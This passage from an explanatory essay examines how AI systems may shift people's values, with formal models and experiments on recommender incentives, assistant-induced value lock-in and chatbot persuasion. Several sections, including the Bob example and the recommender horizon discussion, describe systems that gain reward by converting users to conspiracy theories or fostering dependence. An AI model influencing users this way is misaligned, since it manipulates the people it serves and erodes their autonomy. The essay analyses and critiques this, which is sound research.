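The model seems to leave out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system deceives the person, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on such omissions. To account for these differences, designers have to decide which facts about influence matter and then measure them, which is harder than collecting scores.

All these failures occur in small examples with invented numbers, which prove that something can go wrong but don't show how often it does. The analysis also assumes that designers already know how a person would score every step in every state and how each action changes the person. Real systems would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder.

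### Longer and shorter horizons in recommender systems

A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time optimises real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Such a system could get more clicks by shifting users' tastes towards content that people click on more often.

Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which the person has two states, nothing is random, and the second state is permanent. If the best average reward is higher after influence than without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. In Bob's case, the average is 100 per step after influence and 10 without it, and planning three steps ahead is enough.

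A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the site less later. A system that looks one step ahead accounts only for the click, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait reduces engagement over time. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also allow a system to learn that addictive habits increase engagement.

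It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. After each round, it retrains its predictions on the resulting sessions. The new predictions include each video's effect on what users watch next, and the site uses them to choose videos in the next round. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the site ends up with the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose, although it never plans more than one recommendation at a time.

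Real sites change too quickly and predict too poorly to fit this argument exactly. It is still an open question whether recommenders in use have learned harmful long-term strategies, and the work Carroll and colleagues describe on learning how users' preferences change used simulated users.

The same problem complicates a recent proposal for chatbots. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings of single conversations miss harms that build up slowly, such as lost skills, weaker relationships and emotional dependence. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Specialists who lose expertise may also get worse at noticing the AI's errors, which would change their ratings. Denton and colleagues therefore want alignment methods to account for long-term well-being.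 But a system that maximises a long-term measure has more time to benefit from changing people, so a poor measure of well-being could do more damage than a poor rating of a single answer.

### When an assistant remembers who its user was

A personal AI assistant could slow people's moral development by reflecting their past values back at them, even if it had no incentive to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a population in which everyone has such an assistant.

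V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the norm that currently suits the user's society. At each step, the assistant moves its model part of the way towards the user:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t)).

The user's values change as well:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration.

The update rate λ sets how quickly the assistant learns about the user, and the learning weight w sets how quickly the user adapts to the norm. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equation it sets how strongly the assistant influences the user. Social influence pulls users towards the average of their neighbours.

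Suppose the user and the assistant both start at 0, and the norm suddenly moves to 1. In this example, α is 0.3, w is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, and there is no social influence or random exploration.

| Step | User with assistant | Assistant's model | User without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.27 |

In the second step, for example, the norm pulls the user up by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the assistant pulls them back by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

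The gap is small after three steps but grows. Without the assistant, the user is halfway to the new norm after 7 steps and has covered 90% of the distance after 22. With the assistant, reaching those points takes 41 and 181 steps. The assistant's slow learning causes most of the delay. If λ were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the user would be halfway after 11 steps.

If the norm keeps moving at a steady speed v, the user ends up following at a constant distance of

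v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the same numbers, the user is 70v behind the norm, compared with 10v without an assistant. If the norm moves by 0.01 per step, the user is 0.7 behind instead of 0.1. The distance between the user and the assistant is only v/λ, or 0.2, and doesn't depend on α. Users in the model decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well it matches their own values, so they keep using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

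In a simulation of 1,000 users with values in 60 dimensions, recovery from a sudden change in the norm took longest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The numbers in the example fall within these ranges.

The slowdown can spread to the norm itself if institutions respond to what people currently value. Let κ be the rate at which the norm moves towards the population's average values. The steady speed of the norm is then

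v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where v is now the speed that outside forces would produce on their own. If κ is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, the norm moves at half of v without assistants and at one eighth of v with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

### What the norm model assumes

Tomašev and colleagues prove that when the norm moves steadily, a higher α always increases the total error, so the best fixed value is as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from the equations, because the assistant can only pull users towards their own past and so can never help them understand a new situation. If it pulled them towards the norm with the same strength, the user in the example would reach 0.78 after three steps instead of 0.20. Real assistants probably do some of both, for example by telling people about research or laws that have changed since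 they formed a view.

The model also defines the norm as the right direction of change, and nothing in it can distinguish a good change from a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if the change is the erosion of human rights, an assistant that slows people's adaptation protects them.

In this model, lock-in after a single change in the norm is long but temporary. As long as λ and w are above zero, the assistant eventually catches up with the user, its pull disappears, and the user reaches the new norm if there is no social influence. People who use assistants for a limited time might still never reach it. A step has no fixed length, so 181 steps could represent a month or a lifetime.

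The paper also warns that distinct cultures may merge into one average. In its main model, this would happen even without the AI assistants. If two groups have fixed norms of +1 and −1, strong social influence between them brings everyone close to 0, and the assistants' pull has disappeared by then. AI does become a cause of the merging in an extension where developers give every assistant the same central values.

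To reduce lock-in, Tomašev and colleagues suggest lowering α and raising λ whenever the user is far from the current norm. If the system lowers only α, its model of the user stays near the old norm and later pulls the user back. Either change requires the system to know the current norm. A real assistant would need some substitute measure of it, and choosing that measure would mean deciding which social changes people should adapt to.

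The simulated population never changes, so the model also leaves out generational replacement. Young people with few settled views might be less attached to the past, or they might form their first views with an assistant's help.

### Experiments on values and moral judgments

The most important unknown in these models is how strongly AI systems influence people and for how long. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot changes people's values even when it tries not to. In the preregistered experiment, 200 US adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they completed a values questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6.

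For the second dilemma, 150 participants first discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The outcome was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. Compared with the group that read the summary, the three chatbot groups moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference was close to zero by the third dilemma, so the shift faded within a session that typically lasted 29 minutes.

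This looks much more like a passing influence on the judge's state than like value drift. It could still affect training data, because chatbots usually ask for ratings during or just after a conversation, when such an effect would be strongest. The company would then be measuring values that its own product had just shifted.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9. One scenario was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below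 5.

| Condition | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argues for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The evidence suggests that the effect persisted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing, but the differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant.

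The design also makes the effect hard to separate from regression to the mean. An unusually high or low rating is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average, which is also the direction in which the chatbot pushed. If ratings average 5.4 and the correlation between a first and a second rating is 0.8, a first rating of 7.48 would fall by about 0.4 without any persuasion, close to the 0.5 that the lenient chatbot achieved. A first rating of 3.19 would rise by about 0.4, only a third of the 1.25 that the strict chatbot achieved.

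The neutral condition doesn't control for regression to the mean, because high and low first ratings move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out. Choosing the direction at random for each scenario would have avoided the problem. The evidence for a real effect is therefore stronger for strictness than for leniency, though it comes from only 26 people.

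### Changes in belief and changes in value

A person can change a judgment because their beliefs or values have changed. Suppose someone values their time at $0.50 a minute. A taxi costs $8 more than the bus, and they believe it saves 10 minutes. The saved time is worth $5 to them, so they take the bus. An assistant could get them to take the taxi by convincing them that it saves 20 minutes or by making them value each minute at $1, since either change makes the saved time worth $10 to them.

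Timing a few journeys would distinguish the two people. If the taxi really saves 10 minutes, the person with the false belief will go back to the bus, but the person who has come to value time more will keep taking the taxi.

In a DR-MDP, θ includes both beliefs and values. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only their beliefs have, but they explain that current methods for learning rewards don't separate beliefs from values. A designer could model beliefs separately and score each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so the system would gain nothing by deceiving anyone.

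Scoring by correct beliefs would largely settle Bob's case, because a conspiracy theorist presumably has false beliefs. It wouldn't settle Diana's, because she knows when she is energised that she won't want nudges when she is tired, so her preferences in the two states conflict even though she has the facts. It also requires someone to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for the length of a taxi ride than for a political dispute.

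Most experiments on AI influence measure beliefs or opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is better evidence that the effects last than the newer studies offer, but a person who drops a conspiracy theory after seeing counter-evidence may have the same values as before.

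*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured belief change in 1,035 people after manipulative conversations with GPT-4o. Ratings of statements such as "AI can provide emotional support" moved up or down by an average of about 16 points. That average includes ordinary inconsistency in how people rate statements, so it overstates the chatbot's influence. The researchers measured beliefs only immediately after the conversations.

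People also change their opinions after fairly neutral conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with a balanced chatbot. The 28-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of opposition than the 59%, though a rough one, because each group had fewer than 30 people. Of those whose chatbot always agreed with them, 33% changed their opinion, about the same as with the balanced one, but someone who already holds an opinion may become more confident in it without changing sides.

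In two experiments, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Their beliefs may have changed because the AI was more helpful than they expected, or they may have come to want a listener who never needs anything in return. To separate these explanations, researchers could first accurately tell everyone how helpful people find each kind of listener. If sharing with an AI still shifted later choices as much, a change in belief would be a less likely explanation.

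## Whether a deeper rule stays fixed when values change

Someone who gives up meat or starts to enjoy opera seems to want different things. Several economists and philosophers have argued that something deeper in such a person stays the same. In the formula P(j|x) = Σ P(θ|x) P(j|x,θ), this would mean that P(j|x,θ) stays fixed and only the judge's state θ changes. Concept drift would then be covariate shift at a deeper level, as when a fall in approval came from replacing experts with novices. A system that had learned the deeper rule could keep using it and would only need to work out people's current state.

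The proposals differ in what they hold fixed: tastes, the ranking of reasons, conditional desires, or the method people use to revise their values.

### Fixed tastes and acquired skills

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, and thought that economists who cited changed tastes were usually covering up a failure to find the explanation.

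In their model, people don't value goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do value, and only the taste for those things is fixed. Music appreciation M, for example, depends on the time t spent on music and on a skill S that grows with past listening:

M = M(t, S).

Suppose an hour of opera gives a novice 1 unit of appreciation and an experienced listener 3. If both value a unit at $4, the novice will pay $4 for the hour and the experienced listener $12. A novice who gains experience can become willing to pay $12 without any change in taste, because each unit of appreciation takes less time.

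Past heroin use makes euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a user takes 10 doses a month, and each dose produces one unit of euphoria. A year later, each unit takes 3 doses, and the user takes 18 doses a month to get 6 units. Heroin use has risen by 80% and euphoria has fallen by 40%, but the user's taste for euphoria hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker explain fashion similarly, as a constant desire for social distinction that people satisfy with different clothes as the old ones become common.

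Acquired skill plausibly explains why people come to like opera, and it might also explain why users come to like technical answers as they learn a subject. Moral change is harder to explain this way. When someone stops supporting a ban on interracial marriage, a defender of fixed tastes could say that the person always wanted a fair society and has become better at recognising one. But this only redescribes the change unless there is a separate measure of that skill.

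### Fixed reasons and changing attention

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) hold a person's ranking of reasons fixed and let the person's attention vary. At any moment, only some properties of the options are motivationally salient, meaning that the person focuses on them when forming a preference. The person prefers the option whose salient properties rank higher.

In their example, someone chooses between four cakes and ranks the possible combinations of properties in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither.

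| Salient properties | Resulting preference |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy cake, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Either sweet cake over either plain one |
| Health only | Either healthy cake over either unhealthy one |
| Neither | Indifferent between all four |

Suppose this person is offered a plain healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one. They take the healthy cake if they are thinking about health, and the sweet one if they are thinking only about sweetness. Their preference reverses even though their ranking of reasons stays the same.

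Dietrich and List prove that a single ranking of this kind exists if preferences satisfy two conditions. The person must be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. And a newly salient property must not change the person's preference between two options that both lack it. The proof also assumes that if two states of attention are possible, the state containing only their shared properties is possible too.

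This model fits the hypothetical case of teddy bears made partly from human brain tissue, which people might judge differently depending on whether they thought first of pets or of servants. It also describes how people can be influenced without being told anything false. For example, a shopping assistant that always mentions calories first could change what people buy without changing how they rank health against sweetness.

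Dietrich and List doubt that new information can always explain such reversals while preferences over fully described outcomes stay fixed. A person who only learns facts in the standard way must already have given some probability to every relevant outcome, so they can't start to care about something that had never occurred to them. Such a person would also have no reason to stay out of a pub for fear of what they would want once inside.

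### Fixed conditional desires

Richard Bradley's version starts from a rule for revising beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to know how people should revise their beliefs when evidence makes something more likely but not certain. If p is the old probability, q is the new one, and the A_i are possibilities of which exactly one is true, Jeffrey's rule is

q(B) = Σ p(B|A_i) q(A_i).

Suppose dark clouds raise someone's estimate of the chance of rain from 20% to 80%. They think a traffic jam has a 50% chance if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the clouds give them no reason to change either figure. Their estimate of the chance of a jam then rises from 18% to 42%. As with covariate shift, the calculation applies the old conditional probabilities to a new mix of cases.

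Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, applies the idea to desires. Let v(X) be how good it would be to learn that X is true, on a scale where learning nothing new scores 0. The conditional desirability of X given A is

v(X|A) = v(X and A) − v(A),

which is how much the news of X adds if A is already known. If w is the person's desirability function after a change of belief, Bradley's condition is that w(X|A_i) = v(X|A_i) for every X and every A_i. It follows that

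w(X) = Σ v(X and A_i) q(A_i|X) − k, with k = Σ v(A_i) q(A_i).

The constant k resets the scale so that no news still scores 0. It measures how much better the world now looks than the person expected.

In one of Bradley's examples, a guest with hay fever has a friend who sometimes serves lunch outside, regardless of the pollen. Suppose eating outside scores 10 when pollen is low and −5 when it is high, and eating inside scores 2 either way. The guest thinks there is a 50% chance of eating outside. Low pollen on its own scores 6, the average of 10 and 2, and high pollen scores −1.5, the average of −5 and 2. So the conditional desirability of eating outside is 10 − 6 = 4 given low pollen, and −5 − (−1.5) = −3.5 given high pollen.

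| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of low pollen | 20% | 80% |
| Eating outside, given low pollen | 4 | 4 |
| Eating outside, given high pollen | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Eating outside, overall | −2 | 2.5 |
| Eating inside, overall | 2 | −2.5 |

Because the place doesn't depend on the pollen, the overall figure for eating outside is the average of the two conditional figures, weighted by the chance of each kind of day. After the forecast it is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3.5) = 2.5. The full formula gives the same answer, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and subtracting k, which is 4.5, leaves 2.5. The guest now hopes to eat outside, although their attitude to eating outside on either kind of day hasn't changed.

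Bradley applies this rule only to changes of preference that come from changes in belief, not changes in taste. If the guest came to love outdoor meals so much that one on a low-pollen day scored 14, its conditional desirability would rise from 4 to 6 and the condition would fail. A developer can therefore use the rule to recognise changes in values, which makes it more useful to them than the claim that tastes never change.

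The condition can also fail for other reasons. Someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by stepping on it may change many attitudes that the information alone would not have changed. Bradley's model covers only the rational effects of learning, but even these can break the condition. For example, learning that a well-informed friend is taking the bus can make you more confident that it will be on time. Bradley therefore treats such rules as aids to judgment rather than laws of thought. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, goes further, objecting that the model is unrealistic and leaves out an important way that preferences change.

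A researcher can measure conditional desires without waiting for the condition to come true. Bradley's earlier paper *Conditional desirability* explains that these desires are part of a person's present attitudes and may differ from what the person would feel after learning that the condition is true. The researcher could ask the guest before the forecast how much they would like to eat outside, supposing that pollen is low, and ask again afterwards.

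### A fixed method of revising values

In the last version, values can change completely, and only the way people revise them stays fixed. We can write this as θ_new = F(θ_old, e), where e is what the person has learned or thought about and F stays the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI, relies on something like this. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where the results agree.

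Carroll and colleagues compare this to ideal observer theory, in which the right judgment is the one a fully informed, impartial and calm person would make. The philosopher Roderick Firth required such an observer to be omniscient. Nobody can be omniscient, so an AI system would have to predict the observer's verdict from F. Any mistake about F would grow with each round of reflection.

Even if we know F exactly, reflection may lead different people to different principles. Suppose F says that when two principles conflict, a person gives up the one they hold less firmly. Ana holds "never lie" with strength 55 and "never hurt anyone's feelings" with strength 45, and for Ben the numbers are reversed. When they think about white lies, Ana gives up sparing people's feelings and Ben gives up honesty, even though they follow the same rule and started only slightly apart.

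The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose Carla holds "never lie" at 60, "never hurt anyone's feelings" at 55 and "tell friends when their work is bad" at 50. If she thinks about white lies first, she drops the principle about feelings and keeps the other two. If she thinks about criticism first, she drops the duty to criticise, then drops the principle about feelings when she considers white lies, and is left with only "never lie". She might then notice that she no longer has a reason to drop the duty to criticise, and restore it. A better method of reflection can therefore remove this effect of order, but it wouldn't make Ana and Ben agree, because each follows their own firmest conviction.

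Reflection leads everyone to the same values only if F shrinks the differences between people. If each round halves the distance between any two people who consider the same arguments, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth. Nobody has shown that human reflection works like this for values in general. It may bring people closer on some questions, such as whether slavery is acceptable, and leave them as far apart as before on others. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by acting only where people would agree after reflection, but nobody knows how much they would agree.

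Convergence wouldn't prove that the result is right, either. A cult that brings every recruit to the same beliefs also shrinks their differences.

### When a fixed rule excludes nothing

The main objection to all these proposals is that a fixed rule is too easy to find. Suppose 70% of people approve of an answer in January and 40% approve of it in June. If θ may include anything, it may include the month. P(j|x,θ) is then fixed at 70% for January and 40% for June, and only θ has changed. The same method can fit any record of judgments, so no record could prove it wrong, and it doesn't predict the approval rate for July.

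Stigler and Becker accepted that their thesis couldn't be proved directly and called it "trivial", because it amounts only to advice to apply standard economics as far as possible. They asked readers to judge it by whether it produced useful predictions. To produce them, the thesis needs limits on what θ can include and a way to measure θ without relying on the judgments it is meant to explain.

| What stays fixed | What researchers must measure separately | What would count against it |
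|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Skill, such as how many musical themes a listener can recognise | People with equal skill, prices and incomes choose differently |
| Ranking of reasons | Which properties people are thinking about | People thinking about the same properties rank the same options differently later |
| Conditional desires | Preferences on a supposition, before and after some news | These preferences change although the person learned only the news |
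| Method of revising values | The method itself, written down in advance | People who reflect end up somewhere it didn't predict |

Dietrich and List reply that a complete test of their model needs hypotheses about which sets of properties can be salient together, which circumstances make them salient, and how reasons are ranked. But even one of these hypotheses gives the model some testable content. If at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference, so anyone who ranks nine cakes without ties would refute the hypothesis. The ranking in the cake example also rules out preferring the plain unhealthy cake to the sweet healthy one, whichever properties the person attends to. If the person did prefer it, a defender could add another property, such as whether a cake reminds them of childhood. That explanation would be empty unless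 it also predicted which other cakes they now like, in which case it would be reasonable.

In Stigler and Becker's account of addiction, a tax should reduce use of harmfully addictive goods much less than use of beneficially addictive ones. But they also suggest using the response to prices to judge whether an addiction is harmful. A researcher who sorts addictions this way can't use the same responses to test the prediction, and would need separate evidence of harm, such as medical records.

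Bradley's condition is the easiest of the four to test, since it needs only two rounds of questions. But a failure doesn't show whether the person's tastes changed or they learned something the researcher didn't record. The method of revising values is the hardest to test, because no one has described it in enough detail to predict what values a given person would end up with.

### A law of change does not choose a judge

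Suppose researchers found a complete law. It would give the chance that any event moves a person from one state to another, and every judgment the person would make in each state. An AI system could use the law to predict people's judgments, but it would still need to know whose judgments to act on.

Carroll and colleagues discuss this using their Dynamic Reward MDP, the model in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Adding Bob's state θ to the state of the world allows a single reward function to cover every case, but many functions can do this, and adding θ doesn't determine which to use. One scores each conspiracy theory as Bob would when he sees it, and another always scores it as the original Bob would. Both functions are fixed, and the law of how Bob changes is the same for both.

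The most obvious reading of the combined model is real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's state at that moment. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is already a choice, because it ignores how the person would judge the step from the new state it leads to.

They also prove, more generally, that a designer can rewrite any rule for scoring a person's whole history as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward, however the rule combines the person's earlier and later judgments. To do this, the designer includes the full history in the state and gives the entire score at the end. Because this works for every rule, the existence of a fixed reward is no reason to pick one rule over another.

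### The poet and the nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether people have reason to satisfy desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on lasting. If you want to swim this afternoon, you probably want it only if you'll still feel like it then. But a young person may want to be a poet whether or not the desire lasts. Many people would say that if it fades, the older person has no reason to write poems. They also tend to think that they should plan for desires they will have in thirty years, and Parfit challenges them to explain why future desires should count today if past ones don't.

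In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, whom her husband can no longer speak for.

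An AI assistant can be in the wife's position. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If Alice had said whether the first instruction should still apply if she changed her mind, the assistant would know what kind of desire it expressed, but it still wouldn't know whether the earlier Alice had the right to bind the later one.

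One objection to siding with the young nobleman is that if the older man has changed too much to release his wife from a promise, it isn't clear why he should still owe the young man's debts. Our sympathy may also depend on the young man's cause. If he had been a fascist who wanted to leave his land to the party, most readers would probably side with the older man. They would then be judging which values are better, and the order in which he held them would matter less than it seemed.

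### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices by the usual method of weighing outcomes by their probability and value. Her best-known example is having a first child. People can't know what it will be like for them until they do it, and it may also change what they care about most, so they can't assign values to the outcomes. Paul suggests that they might instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

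A critic could reply that the chooser can estimate the missing values from other people's experience. If they think there is a 70% chance that parenthood will be worth 10 to them and a 30% chance that it will be worth −5, the expected value is 5.5. Paul answers that people who make such a personal choice by statistics are no longer making it from their own point of view. Another weakness of the statistics is that parents may be glad because parenthood gave them the values by which they now judge it, just as Bob is glad once he is a conspiracy theorist. Paul's alternative has a similar gap, since being curious about a new self, as Bob might be about conspiracy theories, doesn't show that the new self would be better.

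Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), lets a person's different selves share the decision. The value of an option is a weighted average of the values that past, present and future selves give it:

U(a) = Σ β_t u_t(a),

where u_t is the value for the self at time t and β_t is that self's weight. Suppose someone is deciding between law and teaching, and today they score law at −1 compared with teaching. Their younger self would have scored it at −4, and the lawyer they would become scores it at +6. With weights of 20% for the past, 50% for the present and 30% for the future, law comes out ahead by 0.5. With 30% for the past and 20% for the future, it comes out behind by 0.5.

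Pettigrew's approach makes the disagreement explicit, but the answer depends on weights that people can reasonably dispute. It also needs a common scale. If the lawyer's scores are twice as large only because lawyers use stronger words, the average gives those scores too much influence. The career choice even affects whose values count, because someone who goes into teaching will become a teacher with different values and will never become the lawyer.

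Giving weight to future selves is even riskier when an AI system can create them. The original Bob rates being left alone 110 points per step higher than conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob rates conspiracy theories 200 points per step higher than being left alone. A weighted average therefore favours converting Bob once the converted version has more than 35% of the weight.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

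Under other approaches, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it came about. Someone who takes a music course in the hope of learning to love opera wants their tastes to change, can leave the course, and would lose nothing by knowing how it works. A user whose chatbot flatters them into dependence didn't choose to become dependent and might resist if they understood what was happening. Most people would call the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate. But these signs can conflict. A smoker can know exactly how nicotine works and become addicted anyway, and children acquire their first values without asking for them.

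In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn such intuitions into conditions that an AI system could follow. They model a person's preferences in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and they model beliefs separately. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but must meet five criteria for how it changes the person.

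| Criterion | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit | The system can reduce conflict by weakening the better value |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end has few regrets about what happened | The system may have produced the approval |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where a baseline system would have left them | Someone has to choose the baseline and the limit |
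| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind preferences don't grow on average | True facts can mislead if the system selects them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | Some good choices, such as having a child, close off others |

In Kanwal and Tran's example of incoherence, someone works long hours to support their family but harms family life by doing so. An assistant could help them find a job that leaves more time at home. It could also persuade them to care less about their family, which would remove the conflict and improve the measure of coherence just as much.

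Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring everything by the person's final judgment. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so the conversion passes the test. The test would at least protect Derek, who becomes a poet and hates it.

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's average preferences under the AI system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

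Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. They limit Δ_t at every step and also limit its sum over time. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss a serious effect. If a system is equally likely to push a moderate person to either political extreme, the average is still moderate and Δ_t is 0. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this. The sum also counts how long a change lasts. A shift of 0.1 that persists for 100 steps uses as much of the allowance as a shift of 1 that lasts 10 steps, so helping someone quit smoking for good could cost more than briefly radicalising them.

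Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a further difficulty with the baseline. Comparing the system with no intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but it protects the existing path even when that path involves addiction or violence. For an educational system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline.

Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement. The shopping assistant that always mentions calories first would satisfy it, because everything the assistant says is true and it influences shoppers by directing their attention.

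The criteria work better together than separately. Carroll and colleagues argued that scores and transitions alone can't distinguish converting Bob from nudging tired Diana to exercise. Kanwal and Tran's separate record of beliefs can, if the conspiracy theories are false and the nudges are honest. But suppose a system, without saying anything false, gradually turns a casual football viewer into someone who happily organises their life around a club and has no regrets. Two developers could accept all five criteria and still disagree about whether to allow this, because Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of the allowance open.

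## Telling changed situations from changed values

A company can decide whether to follow a change in people's values only if it knows the change has happened. It usually has old judgments, new prompts and responses that nobody has judged, and perhaps an overall approval rate. This evidence is consistent with very different accounts of what people now think.

### Why unjudged cases are not enough

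Two hypothetical worlds have the same old situations, old judgments and new situations. In World A, people still judge as they did before. In World B, everyone has reversed their view, so the new probability of approval in each situation is 1 minus the old one.

If a company has only old judgments and unjudged new situations, its data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any alarm computed from them goes off equally often in both. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off in World A, where nothing is wrong, has only a 5% chance of detecting the reversal in World B. More data of the same kind can't improve this. The company needs new judgments or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Similarly, in the blunt-answer example, the same mix of prompts was consistent with two different approval rates.

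*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) illustrates the limit with 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked borrowers' details and a model's predictions, but not who defaulted. When the experimenters reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, every reading stayed exactly the same. That result was guaranteed by the monitors' design, so the experiment checks the software more than the theory.

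Without any tampering, all four monitors raised an alarm every year from 2012 onwards, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since the model was trained in 2008. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without labels, a company can detect drift only if the inputs change too. A company that gets such an alarm has reason to collect judgments, but it can't tell from the alarm whether people have changed their minds.

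### Choosing which cases to judge again

In the blunt-answer example, overall approval fell from 62% to 38%, and three explanations fitted. They predict different approval rates for each kind of prompt, so the company can test them by asking people to judge some more answers. To distinguish two predicted rates, it needs roughly

n ≈ 4p(1 − p) / d²

judgments, where d is the gap between the rates and p is the rate closer to 50%. The gap is then two standard errors wide, and a cut-off halfway between the rates picks the right one about 85% of the time.

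| Explanations to separate | Prompts | Predicted approval | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift or label shift | Casual | 70% or 47% | About 20 |
| Covariate shift or concept drift | Casual | 70% or 40% | About 10 |
| Label shift or concept drift | Casual | 47% or 40% | About 220 |
| Label shift or concept drift | Medical | 14% or 30% | About 30 |
| Covariate shift or concept drift | Medical | 30% or 30% | No number is enough |

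The company should therefore start with about 20 casual prompts. If approval is still near 70%, the mix of prompts has changed and people haven't. If it is much lower, about 30 medical prompts will distinguish label shift from this version of concept drift. Continuing to test casual prompts, where approval fell, would take seven times as many. Being right 98% of the time takes about four times as many judgments in every row.

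The best cases to repeat are those where the rival explanations' predictions differ most, which may not be the most common cases. Cases where people used to agree also require fewer judgments, because their answers vary less. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 50 judgments, while detecting one from 55% to 45% takes about 100. These figures assume that the company knows the old rate precisely. If it has to measure both rates, it needs about twice as many judgments each time.

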